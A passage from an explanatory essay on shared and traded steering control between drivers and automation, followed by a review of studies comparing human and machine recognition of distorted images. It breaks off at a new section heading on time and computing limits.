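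Operators also need to decide when a fix is good enough to widen the domain again. A common statistical rule is that if a fleet drives n miles without a certain event, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the event occurs less than 3/n times per mile. To show that a failure now happens less than once in a million miles, the cars need to drive 3 million miles without one. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week could do that in about four days, but it would need more than a year to show that a failure happens less than once in 100 million miles. Only miles where the failure could occur count, and few freeway miles pass a closed lane.

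Waymo can't collect those miles without driving on freeways. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. These specialists are trained for the work, but they are still standby drivers.

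## The case for steering together

A specialist in a Waymo test car, like a driver using Level 3 automation, may suddenly have to take over the steering. David Abbink and Mark Mulder, engineers at Delft University of Technology, want to avoid this handover by having the driver steer all the time, with help. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) traces most trouble with automation to people not understanding the machine or its designers not understanding people. A driver whose hands are on a wheel that a motor is also turning can feel what the machine is doing. If it steers towards debris that it has failed to detect, she feels the wheel move the wrong way and holds it back. She doesn't need a warning or a handover because she is already steering.

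Besides haptic shared control (haptic guidance for short) and blending, a designer can use a guardian, which steps in only when a crash is close. The three behave very differently when the machine misreads the scene.

### Guidance through the steering wheel

In haptic guidance, the steering wheel keeps its direct link to the front wheels, and a motor adds torque. A simple controller assumes the driver will hold the steering wheel still, predicts where the car will be in one second, and pushes the steering wheel according to how far that is from the middle of the lane.

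Two springs attached to the same wheel give a fair picture of what happens. The driver's arms pull the wheel towards the angle she wants, θ_h, with stiffness K_h, meaning the torque they apply for each radian that the wheel is away from that angle. The motor pulls towards its own target, θ_m, with stiffness K_m. The wheel settles where the two pulls cancel:

K_h·(θ_h − θ) = K_m·(θ − θ_m), so θ = (K_h·θ_h + K_m·θ_m)/(K_h + K_m)

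Suppose a driver tries to turn the wheel 30° to avoid debris that the machine has not detected, while the machine holds 0° to stay in its lane. If her stiffness K_h is 4 N·m/rad and the machine's K_m is 2, the wheel turns (4 × 30 + 2 × 0)/6 = 20°. If she tenses her arms and raises K_h to 10, it turns 25°. She can still reach 30°, since holding the wheel there against the motor takes only about 1 N·m, roughly the torque from half a kilogram hung from the rim. But she has to notice the shortfall and push harder, and at high speed she may reach the debris before she has done so.

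Now suppose the driver is mistaken. She is looking at her phone and holding the wheel straight, while the machine has detected the debris and aims for 30°. With the original stiffnesses, the wheel turns only 10°. If the wheel's movement startles her and her stiffness rises to 10, the wheel turns only 5°.

| Driver's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Machine's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Wheel angle if only the driver aims for 30° | Wheel angle if only the machine aims for 30° |
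|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loose grip) | 2 | 10° | 20° |
| 4 | 2 | 20° | 10° |
| 10 (tense arms) | 2 | 25° | 5° |
| 4 | 8 | 10° | 20° |

The two angles in each row add up to 30°. Stiffer guidance therefore helps when the machine is right exactly as much as it hinders when the driver is right. An ideal system would stiffen only when the machine is right, but no sensor measures whether it is. The driver's grip is a poor substitute because people tense their arms both when they are confident and when they are frightened.

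Designers have mostly chosen the strength of the guidance by trial and error, as far as Abbink and colleagues could tell from the published experiments. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, note that stiff guidance improves performance but drivers fight it harder and like it less.

One remedy is to vary the stiffness. In an early Delft design, the guidance stiffens as the car nears the edge of its lane, which helps a driver who is drifting off the road. But the added stiffness would work against the driver who swerves round the debris, because she also moves towards the edge of the lane. A machine that has failed to detect the debris cannot distinguish her swerve from a drift. If its stiffness rose from 2 to 8, the wheel would turn 10° instead of 20°.

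When an obstacle appears, another Delft design does the reverse and loosens the wheel around the angle that leads straight into it, so that the driver can easily steer to either side. In very urgent cases it pushes the wheel away from that angle. Once she chooses a side, the motor helps her complete the manoeuvre. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers in a simulator crashed less often with this help and reacted at least 100 milliseconds sooner. The machine must detect the obstacle first, though, so the design helps with sudden events more than with unfamiliar ones.

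### Blending commands

Blending sends the front wheels a weighted average of the driver's command and the machine's:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

With a = 2/3, a driver who turns the wheel 30° against a machine holding 0° gets the effect of 20°. The springs produced the same angle because they also form a weighted average, with a = K_h/(K_h + K_m). But under haptic guidance, the driver can raise her own share by tensing her arms, and the position of her hands always matches the actual steering angle. Under blending, software sets a, and her steering wheel can be at 30° while the car turns as if it were at 20°. To get the effect of 30°, she would have to turn it to 45°.

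Blending lets a designer shift the weight towards the machine when, for example, the driver seems drowsy. Software could also shift it towards the driver in a novel scene, if the machine can detect that the scene is novel.

Abbink and colleagues object to this approach. In the aircraft version they discuss, the pilot's stick movements add to the automatic controller's commands, and they argue that the pilot can't easily tell what the machine is contributing or how to oppose it. The aircraft also responds differently from one moment to the next, which probably weakens the pilot's sense of how it handles, and the pilot needs that sense if the automation fails.

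There is a little evidence that people steer differently once their commands stop acting directly on the vehicle. In *Analysis of human steering behavior differences in human-in-control and autonomy-in-control driving*, Mai, Julius and Mishra (2024) used a formula to predict one participant's steering. In ten runs of ordinary driving, the formula's errors were only random. In ten more runs, a computer drove and used the participant's steering only as a clue to where the car was, and the errors were systematic every time. The study had one participant on a straight simulated road, and the arrangement wasn't quite blending, so it justifies little beyond more research.

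### A guardian at the limit

A guardian system intervenes only when the driver is close to a crash. The Toyota Research Institute has worked on one, called Guardian. The driver steers and brakes as usual, while the system calculates which movements would be safe and corrects any command that would go beyond them. Toyota took the idea from fighter aircraft, whose flight computers keep a pilot's commands within limits the aircraft can survive. The system could use the same sensors and software as a driverless car. Toyota's Gill Pratt, whom de Winter and colleagues quote, has argued that technology intended for self-driving cars can make ordinary cars safer too.

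The best evidence that a guardian can work also comes from a fighter aircraft. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a digital map of the terrain, and repeatedly calculates whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. If the pilot hasn't acted when the last chance to recover is about to pass, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

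Its designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the pilot, and third to preventing collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up too early would ruin their manoeuvres, and they would switch it off. The engineers therefore made it wait until after a competent pilot would normally have acted. A warning that leaves time to respond has to come earlier, when many pilots are still in control, so it produces more false alarms.

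In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep supersonic dive. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The F-16's problem is simpler than a car's because mountains stay where the map shows them, and flying into one is never the right choice. A road guardian must recognise whatever is in front of it, and it may have to choose between hitting an object and steering into another lane. Automatic emergency braking, the most common road guardian, avoids these difficulties by braking only at the last moment, for example when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away. By then there is rarely any doubt that braking is right.

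In the debris example, a guardian that failed to detect the debris wouldn't help an inattentive driver. But it wouldn't oppose an attentive one, and her wheel would turn the full 30° unless the system misclassified the swerve as a danger. For novel scenes, this is an advantage over guidance that pushes all the time. However, the driver gets no help or feedback during ordinary driving, so she learns little about what the machine can detect.

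### What simulators have shown

Abbink and colleagues cite an early experiment in which drivers followed a road while a haptic spring on the wheel guided their steering. Guidance improved their path-following by at least 30 per cent and reduced how much they needed to look at the road by 29 per cent. But as in the debris example, the machine had no information about some obstacles on the road, and drivers hit more of these with guidance than without it, even though the spring was fairly weak.

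Guidance also affects drivers after it stops. De Winter and colleagues draw on an experiment in which 32 people drove at a fixed 100 km/h on an empty simulated road, once without help and once with each of four kinds of guidance. Two kinds pushed on the wheel continuously, one twice as strongly as the other. The other two resembled guardians, and pushed only when the car was heading more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. Near the end of each drive, the guidance cut out without warning just before a bend. The table compares the average distance from the middle of the lane, in metres, on that bend and on an identical one earlier in the drive. It leaves out one of the guardian-like systems, which performed similarly after the cut-out.

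| | Average over the drive | Furthest in the earlier bend | Furthest in the bend after the cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Guidance beyond half a metre | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Continuous guidance | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Continuous guidance, double strength | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Drivers performed best with the strongest guidance, but they also performed worst when it stopped, because they had come to rely on it. They recovered within seconds. The guardian-like systems hardly ever intervened, so they left no measurable after-effect, and they prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance did. But drivers found the simplest one less satisfying than ordinary continuous guidance, and some complained that its sudden pushes were annoying and hard to interpret.

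The experiment also weakens the claim that guidance keeps drivers involved. With the double-strength guidance, some drivers resisted the motor while others almost let go of the wheel. If they had let go completely, the motor would have kept the car within about 0.16 metres of the middle of the lane on average, which is better than most people managed by themselves. A driver who notices this has little reason to keep steering.

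*Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people use the extra safety to drive faster. Its 24 participants drove a 1.8-metre-wide car along a curved simulated road, in a lane that cones narrowed to 2.2 metres. They averaged 113.3 km/h with continuous guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. At the higher speed, a car carries about 15 per cent more energy into a crash. Guidance that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h removed the effect, which suggests that designers can deal with this problem.

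Supporters most often cite a 2008 simulator study in which the automation suddenly failed just before a curve. Every driver who had been leaving the steering to the machine went off the road. Those who had been sharing it were already steering when the automation failed, and they stayed in their lane.

These experiments were short, and most compared guidance with ordinary driving rather than full automation. In 2011 Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence on long-term use, including whether drivers keep their skills or come to trust the system too much. They expected guidance to do better than automation in these respects, but said nobody had proved it.

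### Sharing or trading

For about ten years, Abbink and his Delft colleague Joost de Winter debated these questions in front of their students, while Sebastiaan Petermeijer looked for common ground. The three later published the exchange, which starts from six pitfalls of automation. People may lose skill and awareness, as Bainbridge worried, but they may also swing between too little work and too much, take new risks, trust the machine too much, or distrust it and turn it off.

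Abbink argues that these pitfalls come from trading control, not from automation itself. The same software that steers a car alone can also push on the wheel while the driver holds it. The driver then keeps practising, has a steadier workload, and learns from the forces where the machine is weak. Trading works in aviation, he says, because airlines select and train their pilots, pair them up, and usually give them far more time to respond than a driver has. He accepts that a system should drive alone once its manufacturer is willing to take responsibility for what it does, but until then the driver should keep her hands on the wheel because she will take the blame.

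De Winter answers that sharing control helps drivers very little. On the road with the cones, guidance brought them an average of 13 millimetres closer to the middle of the lane, and automation already does that task better than people. He also finds most of the six pitfalls in shared control. Guidance made people drive faster. Its forces can be too faint to notice, so a driver may not know whether the system is on. Research on how people learn movements suggests that physically guiding them doesn't help and may hinder learning. Drivers who want to change lanes have to push against a system that steers to stay in the lane, and in a survey they trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control.

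He gently mocks a comparison that supporters like, in which driver and car communicate as a rider and horse do through the reins. He points out that horse riding is difficult and has one of the worst injury records of any pastime.

De Winter's most serious argument concerns emergencies. In a simulator experiment, researchers compared an automated system that steered around a pedestrian by itself with one that shared control with the driver. They also tested a faulty version that steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter uses the results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the machine acted correctly in 990 and did the worst possible thing in the other 10. The machine alone would have 10 collisions. Sharing control would lead to 55 collisions with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance, mostly because drivers steered badly while the machine was steering well. He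 calculates that the machine alone would still do better than shared control if it failed in a quarter of emergencies.

The calculation is sound for hazards the machine was built to recognise, such as pedestrians. It is much less useful for a bear or a load of fallen furniture, where the machine might fail far more than a quarter of the time. De Winter's figures are based on the average emergency and Abbink's argument on unusual ones, so which matters more depends partly on how often each kind occurs.

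The two also disagree about whether automatic emergency braking belongs in the comparison. Abbink wants to leave it out because it acts only when a person no longer could, and nobody relies on it to slow the car in normal traffic. De Winter accuses him of excluding the most successful example of traded control in order to win. Abbink has the stronger argument. A system that takes over for the last second of an emergency doesn't need hours of human supervision, so its success is weak evidence about systems that do. But its success also supports guardians rather than the continuous guidance he recommends.

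Petermeijer suggests that the choice should depend on how complex the surroundings are. On a quiet motorway, a machine can drive alone and give plenty of notice before it needs help. Where its limits are hard to predict, drivers do better with their hands on the wheel. In a crowded city centre, he expects that even shared control would have to switch off. He and his colleagues had compared trading control with sharing it on a test track. In both cases, the same software steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers who traded control took over, which turned the automation off, while those who shared it pushed back against the motor. Both approaches had their annoyances, but drivers preferred sharing.

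His compromise is a sensible way to choose where to use each system, although he presents it as a hypothesis and concedes that there is little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers attentive. Novel scenes make it harder to apply, because a simple road can suddenly become difficult, as when a sofa falls off a lorry on a quiet motorway. A designer who picks traded control for that motorway is choosing it for ordinary conditions, but the driver must deal with the sofa under whatever arrangement is in use at the time.

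### When the automation fails on purpose

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delft experiment on whether drivers felt in control of a car whose automation was sometimes dangerously wrong. Meaningful human control is a standard for automated systems, and it has two main conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands her role.

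Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along a two-lane rural road. The car held 50 km/h by itself while other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so they repeatedly had to overtake with cars coming the other way. After one drive without automation, each person did four with haptic guidance and four with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, a push of more than 0.2 N·m on the wheel switched off the machine's steering, which faded back in once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

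In each of the eight automated drives, the machine behaved as if it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system was unfinished and that they might have to intervene.

Drivers reacted sooner with haptic guidance, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and used less peak force. They also kept a slightly larger margin from the motorcyclist, measured as time to collision. They intervened more often, which George and colleagues interpret as a sign of engagement. The two arrangements did not differ measurably in how much the driver and machine steered against each other or in how smoothly the car moved.

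The large difference in reaction time may partly reflect measurement, because the researchers had to detect reactions differently in the two conditions. With haptic guidance, they counted the moment when the driver's torque began to oppose the motor's. With traded control, they counted the moment when her push switched the machine off. A driver who is already holding the wheel firmly may register as opposing the motor almost at once. The margin from the motorcyclist is a fairer comparison because it means the same thing in both conditions. The advantage there was much smaller, and its p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence in a study that tests eight such differences.

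Drivers also rated haptic guidance higher for control, safety, trust and the sense of working together, though the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. They felt about equally responsible under both arrangements. Several said subtle forces helped them understand the machine, while forces that opposed their intentions made them feel it was taking control away. One driver felt less responsible under haptic guidance because it seemed to force certain moves.

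Drivers' feeling of control was a poor guide to their actual control. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they felt, and the data supported only one. The more a driver's steering conflicted with the machine's, the less the driver felt that the machine understood her. The machine followed a fixed path whatever the driver did, so this feeling did not reflect any real understanding. A second link was statistically significant but the opposite of what they had predicted, because people who reacted later to the failure felt more in control.

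George and colleagues present their results as a first trial of a method for measuring meaningful human control, and they don't claim to have settled which arrangement is better. Their participants were few, young and mostly from the university, the danger was simulated, and drivers could not brake. Neither version of the automation was state of the art, and the traded-control version had no takeover warnings, which a commercial system might well provide.

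They also point out that in their experiment the person was always right about the motorcyclist and the machine was always wrong. This corresponds to the driver who swerves round debris that the machine has missed. They recommend testing the opposite case, such as a car in the driver's blind spot that only the machine has detected, where a driver who pushes back against the motor would be steering into a crash.

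## Whether people still recognise unusual images better than machines

Much of the case for a human driver depends on people coping better than machines with scenes that neither has seen before. Researchers have tested part of this by distorting photographs in various ways and asking people and vision models to name the object in each one. People did better on most of these tests until about 2020. The best models now match or beat people on most of them, though they tend to fail on different images than people do. The tests cover only one of the kinds of novelty that a driver encounters.

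### When people were clearly ahead

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had people and three well-known neural networks, all trained on ImageNet, sort images into 16 categories, such as dog, truck or bear. They altered the images in twelve ways, including removing the colour, blurring, rotating and adding random noise. The human participants gave 82,880 answers in a laboratory. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that limited how long the brain could go on processing it, and then clicked on a category.

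People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur, rotation and noise. When the noise was strong, one network labelled almost every image a bottle, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, but the skill rarely carried over to others. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either scored close to chance on the other. A network trained on eight distortions at once was still right only 11 to 14 per cent of the time on the kind of noise left out of its training. Guessing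 would give about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70.

This matches the assumption in Koopman's calculation about rare road events that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argued that a self-driving car should be able to recognise things in a shower of confetti even if it has never encountered one, as a person can at a carnival. But their networks had learned from about a million images at most, very few by present standards.

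### Texture and shortcuts

One explanation for the networks' fragility was that they relied on texture. In 2019 Geirhos and others made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People nearly always identified the cat, while standard networks often classified the image as an elephant. Noise and blur ruin fine texture long before they hide an outline, so an observer that relies on texture will fail before one that relies on shape.

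The explanation now looks too simple. An image with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on either. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured the effect. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and build up a description from local patches. These networks relied mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline), though newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

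Texture may be one example of a shortcut, a rule that works on the training images and on test images from the same source but fails elsewhere. If nearly every photograph of a bear in a training set shows a forest, a network can score well by detecting trees. Nobody will notice the problem until the network has to classify a bear in a different setting, such as a street.

### Larger training sets

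By 2021 the gap had narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered images. The models differed in design, training method and number of training images, which ranged from about one million to nearly a billion.

The number of training images mattered most. Ordinary networks trained on far more data did much better than those trained on ImageNet, and Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, beat people by a large margin overall. Changing the training method often made little difference. Most networks that learned without labels did no better than those that learned with them. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, made networks more vulnerable to ordinary image distortions.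 Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50 per cent.

People still did better than machines on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images, and images with conflicting shape and texture. All five remove fine detail or make it misleading, so they test recognition by overall shape.

The comparison was unfair in two ways. People had only 200 milliseconds to look at each image and might have done better with more time. The largest models were trained on so many images that nobody could be sure similar distortions were not among them. Geirhos and colleagues thought the 400 million captioned images used to train the model CLIP probably included many grey or low-contrast pictures, but few of the stranger distortions.

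### A test for models trained on the web

The second problem grew as training sets got larger, so Li and colleagues replaced ImageNet-C with LAION-C, which uses six more unusual distortions.

Each distortion comes in five strengths, from one that barely hinders recognition to one that makes it nearly impossible. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 photographs in each of 16 classes, which gives about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 models and 19 students. Each student saw 600 images, for a total of 11,400 answers, and had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more to click on a class. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths.

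| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of similar colour replace the tiles of a grid | 51 | 58 | 54 |
| Vertical Lines | Short, bent vertical strokes replace the picture | 44 | 55 | 58 |
| Glitched | Bands shift sideways and the colours separate | 71 | 79 | 78 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 53 | 63 | 99 |
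| Geometric Shapes | Hundreds of coloured shapes cover the picture | 34 | 40 | 81 |
| Stickers | Hundreds of scraps from other photographs cover the picture | 29 | 36 | 53 |

The best model was far ahead of the best person on the last three distortions and roughly level on the first three. On the strongest version of Vertical Lines, people beat every model.

Picking the best of 58 models separately for each distortion overstates how well machines do, but a single model from the EVA family also did well. It averaged 67.5 per cent over all six distortions, compared with 47 per cent for the average person, though it was two points behind the average person on Mosaic and level on Glitched. The "best person" on each distortion was the best of only about six, because each student saw just two distortions. Those best scores average 55.2 per cent. A larger group would probably have included someone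 better, but it is unlikely that anyone could have closed the 40-point gap on Geometric Shapes.

The largest margins are the hardest to interpret. At full strength, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90 per cent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identify it from whatever background remains visible. This works for ImageNet photographs, which mostly show things in their usual surroundings, but it would work badly for a bear on a residential street, where the background suggests a dog. Li and colleagues also suggest that some models did better because they were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Even if these models were never trained on photographs covered in stickers, they were trained on many images with missing parts, so the test is less novel for them than it looks.

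Most of the information needed to recognise the images in LAION-C survived the distortions, but a large model that had learned from LAION was unable to use it. Li and colleagues showed this by training the model further on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51 to 94 per cent on Vertical Lines, and from 19 to 90 per cent on the strongest version of that distortion. On Stickers it rose from 25 to 67 per cent. The model still recognised 99 per cent of undamaged images.

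This control also limits what LAION-C can prove about progress. Machines still do far better with a distortion once they have trained on it, as they did in 2018. But they have improved at handling distortions before that training, and now do at least as well as a person with no practice.

### Whether people and machines fail on the same images

Equal accuracy can hide large differences. If a person and a machine each misread a fifth of all scenes, it matters a great deal to anyone who wants them to work together whether it's the same fifth. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It begins with the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, c_obs. Two accurate observers will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies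 are p1 and p2 and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. If they fail on the same 20 images, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If they share ten of their 20 errors, they agree on 80 images and κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If they share only four errors, as expected by chance, κ is 0. If they share none, κ is −0.25.

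In the first results, the κ between people and standard CNNs was close to zero on outlines and on images with conflicting cues, so knowing which images people found hard barely helped predict which ones a network would get wrong. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with each other.

Networks seem to make similar errors mainly because of their training data. In the 2021 study, two networks of different design that had both learned from ImageNet had a κ of 0.68 on outlines. Two networks of the same design had a κ of only 0.10 when one had learned from ImageNet and the other from a version of it repainted in the styles of various artists. On silhouettes, however, the two pairs had nearly the same κ (0.71 and 0.67), so the pattern does not always hold. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar images learn the same shortcuts. If so, cars from rival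 manufacturers could make the same mistakes if their training data are similar.

Models trained on more data made errors somewhat more like people's, at least on some images. On sketches, CLIP and a model trained on 940 million images came close to people's pattern of mistakes. But on the twelve sets where models had overtaken people in accuracy, more accurate models didn't match people's errors more closely. Noisy Student, the most accurate of the large models, had a low κ with people, so a large training set can't be enough by itself.

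κ needs careful reading, because it can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. If a person gets 50 per cent right and a model gets 90, they must disagree on at least 40 per cent of the images, and κ can't exceed 0.2. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that earlier comparisons often ignored this limit. They also found that the measure is noisy. With 400 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a single value of κ is about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the size of the gap that the 2021 study found between people and machines. When they reanalysed the older data with proper intervals, the general difference between people and machines survived, but many of the reported differences between one model and another did not.

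Li and colleagues report that κ between people and models on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4, although the caption to their chart gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human. Some of the low κ is due to the difference in accuracy between people and models, which limits how high κ can go. On the Luminance Checkerboard, the best model scored 99 per cent and the average person 53, so κ could hardly have exceeded 0.03. For the best model over all six distortions, though, the accuracies would have allowed a κ of about 0.6, so the difference in accuracy doesn't fully explain the low values.

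Li and colleagues' conclusion is probably right, but this test supports it less well than the older ones. Each student saw a different set of images, so there is no measure of how much people agree with one another. The researchers also seem to have pooled the five strengths, which raises κ because both people and models succeed on the mildest versions and fail on the strongest.

### Sorting images by how hard people find them

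Pooling easy and hard images can hide a change in how observers fail. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the 2021 data by human difficulty. They treated each strength of each distortion as a separate condition and converted people's accuracy in it to a logit, l = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The score for a condition is then

Δ = (l_d − l_ud)/s_ud

where l_d is the mean logit for the distorted images, l_ud the mean for undistorted ones, and s_ud the spread among people on undistorted images. If accuracy fell from 95 to 70 per cent, for example, the logit would fall from 2.94 to 0.85. With a spread of 0.5, Δ would be about −4.2. The scale makes very different kinds of damage comparable, such as a certain amount of blur and a certain amount of warping that people find equally hard.

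Xu and colleagues used a clustering method to split the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People were only guessing in the extreme group, so its results can't be used to study how anyone sees. For the near and far groups, they combined κ with a measure of how often two observers give the same wrong answer, then divided the result by the figure for pairs of people.

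The paper also compared CNNs with two other families of models. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from images paired with text. On moderately difficult images, the vision-language models and the CNNs made errors more like people's than the vision transformers did. On very difficult images, the vision-language models and the vision transformers were closer to people, and the CNNs' κ fell almost to zero on some distortions. These rankings follow the paper's measurements and abstract, but its introduction reverses the order of CNNs and vision transformers. At both levels of difficulty, every model agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other.

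It would therefore be risky to choose a model for a car because it makes human-like mistakes in light fog, since its mistakes in dense fog might be quite unlike a driver's. However, the comparison doesn't show that design causes the pattern, because the model families also differ in their training data. Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from design and how much from data.

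How hard people find an image is also an imperfect measure of how novel it is. The scale would rank a heavily blurred photograph of a car, which is familiar but hard to recognise, as further out of distribution than a clear photograph of a bear on a street, which is novel but easy. But human difficulty may well be more useful than novelty for deciding when a driver needs help.

### What makes a model's errors more human

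The remaining difference may come from the goal of training. Discriminative training teaches a model only to pick the right label for an image, P(y|x). Generative training teaches it how likely the image is, P(x), and thus what the world usually looks like. Researchers have long argued about which kind of training is closer to human vision, but they usually compared models that also differed in design and data.

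Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the design and the data fixed. Their network produces one score for each label. Comparing the scores for a single image gives the probability of each label, as in an ordinary classifier, while their overall size measures how typical the image is. The network can therefore learn both tasks at once by maximising

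L = α·s·L_G + (1 − α)·L_D

where L_D rewards correct labels, L_G rewards a good model of the images, and s keeps the two on a similar scale. With α at 0 the training is purely discriminative, and with α at 1 it is purely generative.

They trained versions with 11 values of α and compared them with people on six tests, including error consistency on the distortions from 2018. On every test, the most human-like version had an intermediate α, between about 0.3 and 0.8. Generative training also made the networks rely more on shape. On images with conflicting cues, the best mixed versions chose the shape nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for people. Chang Ortega and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A network may need only a patch of fur to label an image "cat", but to predict the whole image it must learn how the parts of a cat fit together.

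A purely generative network never learns the labels, so its poor performance at labelling images is unsurprising. The more interesting result is that some generative training improves on purely discriminative training. The mixed networks still agreed with people less than large image generators such as Stable Diffusion did, but those generators had learned from far more data. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work by Wolff and others in which just blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the advantage of generative models, so there may be easier ways to get the same result.

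People agree with one another on these distortions only to a κ of about 0.39, roughly the level at which the two observers in the example above share half their errors. A model that matched people perfectly would therefore still fail on many images that a particular driver would get right. A more human-like model is also not necessarily better for a car, because human-like errors are a drawback if the person and the machine are meant to catch each other's mistakes.

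### From single objects to road scenes

Of the five steps from sensing to action, the 2018 tests examine recognition and, by degrading the images, part of sensing. A model shown a blurred photograph of a bear only had to choose "bear" from 16 possible answers. A driver has no such list and also has to pick out the animal in a wide, moving view, judge how far away it is and guess where it will go.

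They also deal only with covariate shift, which leaves the right label unchanged, as Li and colleagues intended. This makes LAION-C a reasonable stand-in for glare, snow or a dirty lens, although no weather produces an effect like its vertical strokes. It includes no object from outside the 16 classes, and nothing like the police officer at the red light. The results are therefore good evidence against the claim that people always recognise distorted images better than machines, but they have little bearing on Cummings's argument, which concerns judgement in situations the rules don't cover.

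The scoring also doesn't reflect how errors matter in driving. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking a person for a bottle, and an observer who is unsure gets no credit for saying so. A car can slow down when it can't distinguish a child from a bin, so a model with mediocre accuracy and sensible caution might be safer than a more accurate model without that caution.

Whether people or machines recognise unusual images better can depend on how the images are chosen. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Shimon Ullman and others, who cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point a tiny further reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, but machines' accuracy by only 14. Ullman's group concluded that human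 vision used features that the machines lacked. But they had chosen the crops at the point where people failed. When other researchers chose crops at the point where a machine failed, the machine's accuracy dropped by a fairly large amount and people's by a small one. Road tests have the same weakness if engineers collect their hard cases from a machine's failures, since these will include few of the scenes that only people misread.

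The people in these experiments were also unusual. They were mostly students with good eyesight, sitting in a dark booth with nothing else to do, and were probably more alert than a driver three hours into a motorway journey. However, a driver can look again and see an animal move.

Models that handle both images and text can answer open questions about a scene, so researchers could test them more realistically. Li and colleagues tested two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only on labelling images. The models scored 54 and 50 per cent on LAION-C, a little above the average person and well below the best specialised model. Both date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. It would be better to show drivers and current models the same clips of unusual road scenes, ask what they would do next, and score the answers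 by how dangerous the mistakes would be.

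## How limits of time, computing and data shape human and machine vision

People in many of these recognition tests had a fifth of a second to look at each photograph, while some of the models had trained on hundreds of millions of images. A driver can look at a scene for longer, and a car can carry much less computing hardware than a data centre holds. Researchers have shown that limits like these cause only some of the differences between human and machine vision; for the rest, they have not shown a causal link.

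### Time to look

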